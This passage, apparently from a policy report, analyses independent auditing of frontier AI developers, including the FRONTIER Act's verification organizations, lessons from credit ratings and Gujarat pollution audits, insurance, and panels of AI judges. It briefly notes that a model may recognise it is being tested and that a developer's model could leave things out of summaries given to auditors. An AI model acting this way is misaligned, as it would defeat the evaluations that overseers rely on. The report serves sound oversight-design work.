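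Clearer definitions would solve only part of the problem. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that developers seldom make safety claims precise enough to verify. Auditors therefore have to rely heavily on judgment, so their opinions will differ more and a developer will have more to gain from shopping among them.

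### How the FRONTIER Act would work

A bill in Congress would require outside assessments. Three Republicans and three Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, in the House on July 23, 2026. The House sent it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

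The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, provides for two kinds of outside review. One, a yearly compliance audit, would check whether a developer had followed its own published safety framework. Developers would need this audit if, over the previous three years, they had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The developer could pay the auditor, but the payment could not depend on the result, and neither could have a financial interest in the other.

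The largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also need an assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, including for models the company used only internally. The rules for IVOs do not include the ban on result-dependent pay. The bill leaves IVOs' conflicts of interest to later regulations, which would have to cover their funding and their independence from the AI industry.

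Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. An IVO would find this hard to judge. Suppose it values a model's benefits at $20 billion and the damage from a catastrophe at $500 billion. If the chance of catastrophe is 2%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. If it is 5%, the expected loss is $25 billion and the model fails. Two honest IVOs could easily disagree by that much about the probability of an event that has never happened.

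To get a license, an IVO would have to file a plan describing its benchmarks, technologies and methods, and how it would keep them up to date. The under secretary of commerce for AI security, a post the bill would create, would have to find every part of the plan adequate. The SEC has no comparable power over rating agencies' methods. But the IVO's reports would have to describe the methods it used, and a developer that learned those methods could build its safeguards to satisfy them.

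At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it planned to fix any problems, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether the plan was adequate. The under secretary could therefore see whether the developer's reply had changed the IVO's verdict. In Krishnan's experiment with AI auditors, replies that added no evidence sometimes changed the verdict. But the bill doesn't stop a developer from arguing with an IVO before the report is finished.

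If an IVO decided that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to report this. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check whether the findings could be reproduced, but the text does not require a different IVO to do it.

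### Faults of the rating system in the bill

The table compares the bill with the rating system.

| Feature of the bill | Related fault in the rating system | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses its auditor and IVO | Issuers could move to a more lenient agency | Repeats the fault |
| Pay for the compliance audit can't depend on the result | An agency earned the full fee only if it completed the deal | Corrects it for this audit, leaves it open for IVOs |
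| Government approves an IVO's methods | The SEC can't regulate the substance of ratings | Corrects it |
| Government receives the IVO's report directly | Arrangers could hide unwanted ratings | Corrects it once the developer has hired the IVO |
| No disclosure of IVOs approached and dropped | Investors couldn't see which agencies an arranger had rejected | Repeats it |
| No rotation of auditors or IVOs | Agencies had reason to please large, long-standing clients | Leaves it open |
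| IVOs have broad immunity from lawsuits | Investors found it hard to hold agencies liable | Repeats it in a stronger form |
| Yearly government report on the market for IVOs | Three agencies dominated the market | Leaves it open |

Because an IVO's report would go straight to the government, a developer would have to shop for a favorable IVO before hiring one. It could ask three IVOs how they would treat its most doubtful safeguard and hire the one that gave the most encouraging answer. Its filings would name only the IVO it hired. The under secretary might be able to issue a regulation requiring developers to disclose the others they consulted, but the bill doesn't instruct the department to do so.

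Even a fixed fee leaves the IVO with a reason to please its client, who can choose another IVO later. This pressure could be stronger than it was for rating agencies because there would be few clients. Suppose six companies qualified as very large developers, the same number that signed the accord. An IVO that served all six for equal fees would get about 17% of its assessment income from each, so it would need substantial income from other work to meet the SEC's 10% limit on revenue from one client. An IVO with two clients might get half its assessment income from each.

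The bill would protect a licensed IVO from lawsuits over losses caused by a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed. The only exception is willful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $2 billion when a model carried out a cyberattack could not recover its loss from the IVO, even if the IVO had knowingly lied in its report. This protection is broader than that of Rule 436(g), which shielded rating agencies only from liability as experts.

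Some protection makes practical sense because one catastrophe could bankrupt any small assessor, and few would take the work without a limit on their liability or affordable insurance. But a lower limit on damages would have preserved more of the incentive to be careful.

The main penalty for an IVO would be losing its license. The under secretary would have to revoke it if models the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This is a stronger rule than the SEC has applied to the large rating agencies, none of which lost recognition over Enron. It would still be hard to enforce with only one or two IVOs, because revoking a license could leave developers without an assessor.

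The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on the number of IVOs, barriers to new ones and threats to their independence. It could recommend changes but not make them. Its first report would be due a year after the bill became law. There might be little to examine by then, because the department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would not need an IVO until at least a year after the first IVO with room for clients got its license.

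The developer would publish each IVO report but could redact trade secrets, so the bill would probably have allowed many of the redactions that Anthropic made to METR's assessment. But the government could read the full report, and the under secretary could review redactions that officials considered too broad. This is better than a private letter rating, but independent researchers would still have to trust the officials.

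### AI evaluators inside an audit

The bill does not mention AI systems as evaluators, but an IVO reviewing a large company's internal records every six months would have good reason to use them. METR already uses AI in this kind of work. Bot Mutiny reported that Anthropic gave METR free tokens for the November assessment and that METR used them mostly for data analysis. If the tokens were for Anthropic's models, METR used the company's own AI to help analyze the evidence about it.

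Using a model to process data is less risky than letting it decide whether a safety case succeeds, especially if people check the results. An IVO that let a client's model judge safety cases would risk self-preference and shared errors. The bill lists funding, personnel and leadership as matters for the independence rules, but not the source of an IVO's software. Applicants would have to describe their technologies, so the under secretary could reject a plan that relied on a client's model, but the bill does not specifically require rejection.

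Several IVOs might also use the same AI judge. A second assessment would then tend to miss the same faults as the first, even if the two IVOs had different owners and staff.

### State programs and European rules

Connecticut has created a pilot program with up to five approved independent verification organizations (IVOs). A short list gives developers fewer assessors to shop among, but it could protect the first organizations approved from competition, as the SEC's list of recognized rating agencies did. The FRONTIER Act would prevent states from imposing their own audit requirements on AI developers. Its effect on Connecticut's pilot would depend on whether the pilot imposed such requirements.

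An early version of California's failed bill SB 813 would have let private bodies chosen by the state certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a defense in some lawsuits over injuries or property damage. The FRONTIER Act would protect the assessor instead. California's plan was closer to Partnoy's regulatory license, because a certificate would have been valuable to a developer even if nobody trusted the body that issued it.

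The EU relies on a voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, that developers of general-purpose AI models can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, but they choose the evaluators themselves. They can go without an outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if an early search finds nobody qualified. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

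The search exception is reasonable while there are few evaluators, but it gives a developer some room to reject strict ones as unqualified. The AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and in both cases the developer does not choose the evaluator.

### Why supporters want private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want a single national standard to replace different state rules, and they want oversight to focus on the largest developers, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). These arguments support a federal law but not necessarily outside auditors, since government inspectors could also do the assessments.

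The argument for private verifiers rests more on skills and speed. Law professor Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that governments should set goals and license private regulators to compete at meeting them. Private bodies may find it easier to hire AI specialists, and they can change their tests faster than an agency can rewrite its rules. The bill reflects this reasoning by having IVOs propose their own methods and keep them current.

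Competition would improve the methods only if IVOs won business by finding more problems. A developer that chooses its own IVO may prefer one that finds fewer, and the bond market shows how competition can then lower standards. The UK AI Security Institute shows that a government can build a capable testing team of its own, although the institute still depends on developers for access to unreleased models.

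## Who should choose and pay the evaluator

The best evidence on what happens when companies can't choose their auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Most remedies proposed for AI have a precedent in another industry, but few have evidence this good.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly audit. The factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures water and air pollution, and reports to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe an experiment they ran with the regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. For the first group, they made four changes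 over two years:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool. Plants under the old system paid about $480 on average, less than a proper audit usually cost.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter got $700 per audit and the most accurate half got $1,050.

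The engineers also visited a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles from boiler chimneys, and most of the readings were just below it. The engineers found 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

Under the new system, the rate of false compliance was 23 percentage points lower, or about 80%. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants polluted less water. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator usually reserved its toughest penalties for extreme violations, so accurate audits seem to have reduced pollution mainly where they were likely to lead to punishment.

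### Which changes deserve the credit

Plants got all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. But some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors.

The evidence for two of the changes is weaker. When accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, the pollution they reported jumped by 0.26 standard deviations compared with the earlier trend. The pay change applied to every plant in the new system at once, so something else may have caused the jump. Auditors also seemed to become more accurate at plants under the old system after engineers unexpectedly rechecked their work. No comparable evidence isolates the effect of random assignment or the central pool, the two changes that proposals for AI most often copy.

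Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor who faced no rechecks could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings, and a reputation for leniency would still attract clients without assignment. In the earlier condition for honesty, p × L > g, rechecks raised the chance of exposure (p), the higher fee raised the income at stake (L), and assignment lowered the gain from leniency (g).

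The old system already had several safeguards that people now suggest for AI. The regulator certified auditors and could remove them for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Many auditors still reported false readings.

Rechecking would be the hardest change to copy. An engineer can measure a chimney again, but repeating METR's study of Anthropic would take about half a year of one person's work. AI assessors also do far fewer audits. If each report has an independent 20% chance of being rechecked, an auditor who falsifies ten reports has an 89% chance of having at least one of them rechecked, while an assessor who falsifies two has a 36% chance.

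An overseer could instead plant a known fault in a model or safety case and see whether the assessor reports it. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012) that proposes a similar check. This would test the assessor's honesty and some of its skill, although a planted fault may be easier to find than a real one.

### Assigned auditors and pooled fees

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, see significant benefits in having a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or in paying them from a central fund. They cite research showing that car owners prefer lenient inspectors when they can choose. A study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before.

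Regulators have rarely chosen private auditors. Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit schemes. In all nine that used private auditors, the audited company chose and paid them. In the other four, the regulator used public inspectors. The NAIC did hire private firms to assess mortgage securities, but the Senate's plan to assign rating agencies was never tried.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a fund that would select and pay assessors. Leading AI companies might each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and rotate the assessors. The proposal is modeled on Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which began when more than 20 entrepreneurs formed an association to inspect and insure boilers after one exploded at a brewery in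 1865.

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, provide the initial funding. A compulsory levy would be safer, because companies could stop making voluntary contributions when the fund chose strict assessors. The Gujarat experiment didn't test this risk, since the researchers had raised the money themselves.

An assigned evaluator may also lack the expertise the job requires. A random draw might send a specialist in biological weapons to assess a company's cybersecurity, and an assessor may need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases, but this gives the auditor and the company more time to grow close. Raji and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether rotating financial auditors improves their work.

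### Rules on conflicts of interest

If developers keep choosing their auditors, rules can at least limit the other ties between them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends public registers of auditors' financial interests, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers, and limits on selling other services to audited companies. Lead auditors should own no shares in the developer. Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop for an auditor who accepts less access or weaker reporting duties.

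Many of these rules come from financial auditing. In the United States, a board created after the Enron scandal inspects the auditors of public companies and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

Some evaluators have already adopted rules of this kind. The AI Evaluator Forum, founded in December 2025, publishes a standard, AEF-1. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped write the standard, accepts no funding that depends on its results and discloses whether a developer paid. Developers can ask it to remove confidential information from a report but can't have unfavorable findings removed. If SecureBio redacts anything, it says whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

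These rules would have prevented some of the arrangements that rating agencies accepted, such as earning the full fee only when a deal went ahead. But an auditor who follows all of them may still want the client's next contract. Brundage and colleagues recognize this and call for progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors that don't make them depend on the developer. In December 2026, the White House accord and the FRONTIER Act still left the choice of auditor to developers.

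The rules also have to allow for a small field where many experts own shares in AI companies, often ones they can't easily sell. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees of a developer work on narrow technical parts of an audit, but not lead it. Their proposal may also involve a conflict of interest. Brundage leads AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits, and its funders include the AI Underwriting Company, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Two of the paper's contributors work for that company, which could benefit from demand for audits and insurance.

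### Insurers with their own money at stake

The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for making developers buy liability insurance instead of hiring private verifiers. An insurer that underestimates a risk pays the resulting claims from its own capital, whereas a rating agency that overrated a bond lost only future business.

Fire insurance is an encouraging precedent. A fireproof house also protects its neighbors, but its owner isn't paid for this benefit and so may spend too little on safety. An insurer that covers most of the neighborhood gains more of this benefit and so has more reason to pay for prevention, as another essay from the Institute for Law & AI explains.

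Cyber insurance is less encouraging. It took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify clients' security, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Insurers of businesses that use AI similarly can't see which models a client runs or whether its safeguards exist. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

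Catastrophic risks are especially hard to price because insurers have no record of losses. Suppose six developers operate for five years without a catastrophe. If each has the same risk every year, these 30 company-years are consistent, at 95% confidence, with any yearly risk up to about 9.5%. For a $2 billion policy, the expected yearly loss could be $2 million if the risk is 0.1% or $190 million if it is 9.5%.

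The policy limit also weakens the insurer's incentive. If a catastrophe that would cost $500 billion has a 1% chance of happening, society's expected loss is $5 billion, but the insurer with the $2 billion policy expects to lose only $20 million. It has no financial reason to care whether the catastrophe costs $2 billion or $500 billion. A developer could also shop for an insurer that asks few questions, and that insurer might collect premiums for years before discovering its mistake.

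Two variants try to bring in more money or better information:

- **Catastrophe bonds.** Investors put up money in advance and receive regular payments, but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require developers to have a minimum amount of this cover, much as they set liability requirements for nuclear plants and offshore drilling. Investors would still have to estimate the risk.
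- **Shared liability.** Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a plan to make developers partly responsible for one another's catastrophic failures, which might lead them to form a mutual insurer, as some large law firms have. Developers understand the technology better than most insurers do, but to monitor one another they would need access to their rivals' secrets.

Insurance may also depend on the verification it is meant to replace. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that independent verifiers would allow an insurance market to emerge. If so, an insurer would still need someone to assess the developer, but the insurer could choose and pay that assessor. This seems a better use of insurance than expecting insurers to judge frontier models themselves.

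### Government evaluators

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) studied nine American audit systems, including those for aircraft, nuclear cybersecurity and medical software. Government bodies tended to be more involved when the information was sensitive, claims were expensive to verify, and failures could seriously harm outsiders. The paper therefore recommends that governments take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private auditors could handle most reviews of company governance and security, under public oversight.

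A study of who does audits in different industries shows that in aviation, public bodies help design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. The study doesn't measure whether public auditors do better audits. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to examine every covered developer from the start, with private verifiers only as a possible supplement.

A public evaluator doesn't need to win a developer's business, but it can still miss problems. Until 2019, the US government's regular test of facial recognition systems didn't measure differences between demographic groups, according to Raji and colleagues. After an outside group drew attention to such differences, the government found that the systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. If one government body does all the testing, an oversight like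 this could affect every certificate.

### Publishing every evaluation begun

A public register could list each evaluation when it starts and later show either the result or that the developer stopped it. Buyers would then know how many evaluators a developer had tried. The SEC proposed a similar disclosure of preliminary bond ratings in 2009 but never adopted it.

Brundage and colleagues recommend part of this system. Auditors would record their questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing the results, as scientists often do. This prevents an auditor from changing the test to suit the results, but it reveals abandoned audits only if the record is public and someone has to report how each audit ended.

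Developers could get around a register by asking for informal opinions first. AI evaluators make this especially easy, because a developer can privately run the same judge on hundreds of versions of a model or safety case and register only the last one. A register should therefore cover outside evaluators' informal advice, but it can't realistically cover every test a developer runs on its own computers. A strict rule might also discourage developers from seeking criticism early, when it is most useful.

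### Keeping tests secret

A developer can't easily train a model to pass questions it has never seen. SecureBio keeps some of its tests entirely private and compares scores on them with scores on the tests it has shared. A much better score on the shared tests suggests the model has learned them. SecureBio also reports only overall scores, so developers can't identify the questions their model got wrong. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a US government program that began in July 2026, tests models on unseen data in a closed environment.

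Unannounced inspections work similarly. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients found the wards cleaner during inspection periods.

Secret tests can leak through use. If a developer runs the model on its own servers, it may be able to see the questions. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on these questions. Even a developer that sees only overall scores can benefit if it can submit many versions and keep the best one. Secrecy also doesn't stop a model from recognizing that it is being tested.

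### Judges that make different mistakes

A panel of evaluators with different weaknesses is harder to fool with one trick, and it can be more useful than a larger panel whose members share the same weaknesses. Three judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.25 are about as useful as Kohli's panel of nine, whose errors had an implied correlation of about 0.44.

Choosing judges from different companies may not be enough to avoid shared mistakes, since models from different makers often give the same wrong answers. A better method is to measure which judges fail on the same cases and choose a combination whose failures overlap little. People and automated checks can help if they catch mistakes that language models tend to miss.

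The EU's requirement for two ratings on structured securities is a partial precedent for using a panel of AI judges, but two agencies that use similar models may give little more protection than one. AI judges that rarely make the same errors on ordinary cases may share more errors on answers designed to fool the whole panel. A panel of very different judges may also include some that are less accurate.

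### Testing again after release

A developer can change a model or its safeguards after an audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want certificates to state the model version and conditions they cover, and to lapse after a material change or a fixed period. Similarly, an aviation organization must have its certificate amended if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements.

Retesting can also correct a lucky or lenient first result, as new votes do on Arena. It would work better with a different evaluator, because the original one may be reluctant to admit a mistake. In Gujarat, the engineers who repeated the measurements came from institutions that couldn't audit those plants.

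The main weakness is delay, because a retest may come after the model has caused harm, and new models can replace old ones within months. There is also no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new audit. A strict rule could create more work than auditors can handle, while a loose one could let important changes through.

### When one remedy weakens another

Adding evaluators can make a certificate more or less reliable, depending on how their verdicts are used. Suppose each evaluator's error has a standard deviation of one point, an unsafe system is one point below the pass mark, and a safe system is one point above it. The table shows how often each system would get the wrong result if the errors were independent.

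| Rule for approval | Unsafe system passes | Safe system fails |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 16% | 16% |
| Three evaluators, any one can approve | 40% | 0.4% |
| Three evaluators, average score must pass | 4% | 4% |
| Three evaluators, all must approve | 0.4% | 40% |

A developer that can hide unfavorable verdicts benefits from the second rule, whichever rule is official. The last two rules work only if all the verdicts are public or someone other than the developer chooses the evaluators. If the evaluators' errors had a correlation of 0.5, averaging would let the unsafe system pass 11% of the time instead of 4%.

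An evaluator also has to decide how much to publish. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends disclosing methods, limitations and conflicts of interest by default. But if an evaluator publishes all its questions, developers can easily train on them. As a compromise, it could publish its general method and some sample questions, let an oversight body inspect the rest, and release old questions when new ones replace them. This costs more, because someone has to keep writing new tests of similar difficulty.

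An oversight body that judges evaluators by how often they agree with each other could also make them more alike, as S&P warned about the NAIC's plan for rating agencies. Testing evaluators on planted faults would avoid this because the overseer already knows the correct answer.

### Too few auditors and too many secrets

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialized evaluators of frontier AI safety had only a few hundred full-time staff in total. METR had 21 to 50, Apollo Research had about 15 to 20, and the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. Stein and colleagues estimated that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of employees for auditing. One government could therefore hire much of the field and leave few people for private audits or second opinions.

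Accounting firms, law firms and cybersecurity testers could supply more staff, but those staff would need training in AI risks. Until they are trained, strict limits on conflicts of interest may exclude people with rare skills, and there may be only two or three suitable assessors to assign at random.

Confidentiality limits the number of evaluators too, since each one added increases the risk of a leak. Developers can let a few auditors read sensitive documents on company premises, as Anthropic did with METR. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarize or analyze information that is too sensitive to share directly. The auditor would then have to trust a summary without seeing the original, and if the developer's own model wrote it, the auditor could miss whatever the model left out.
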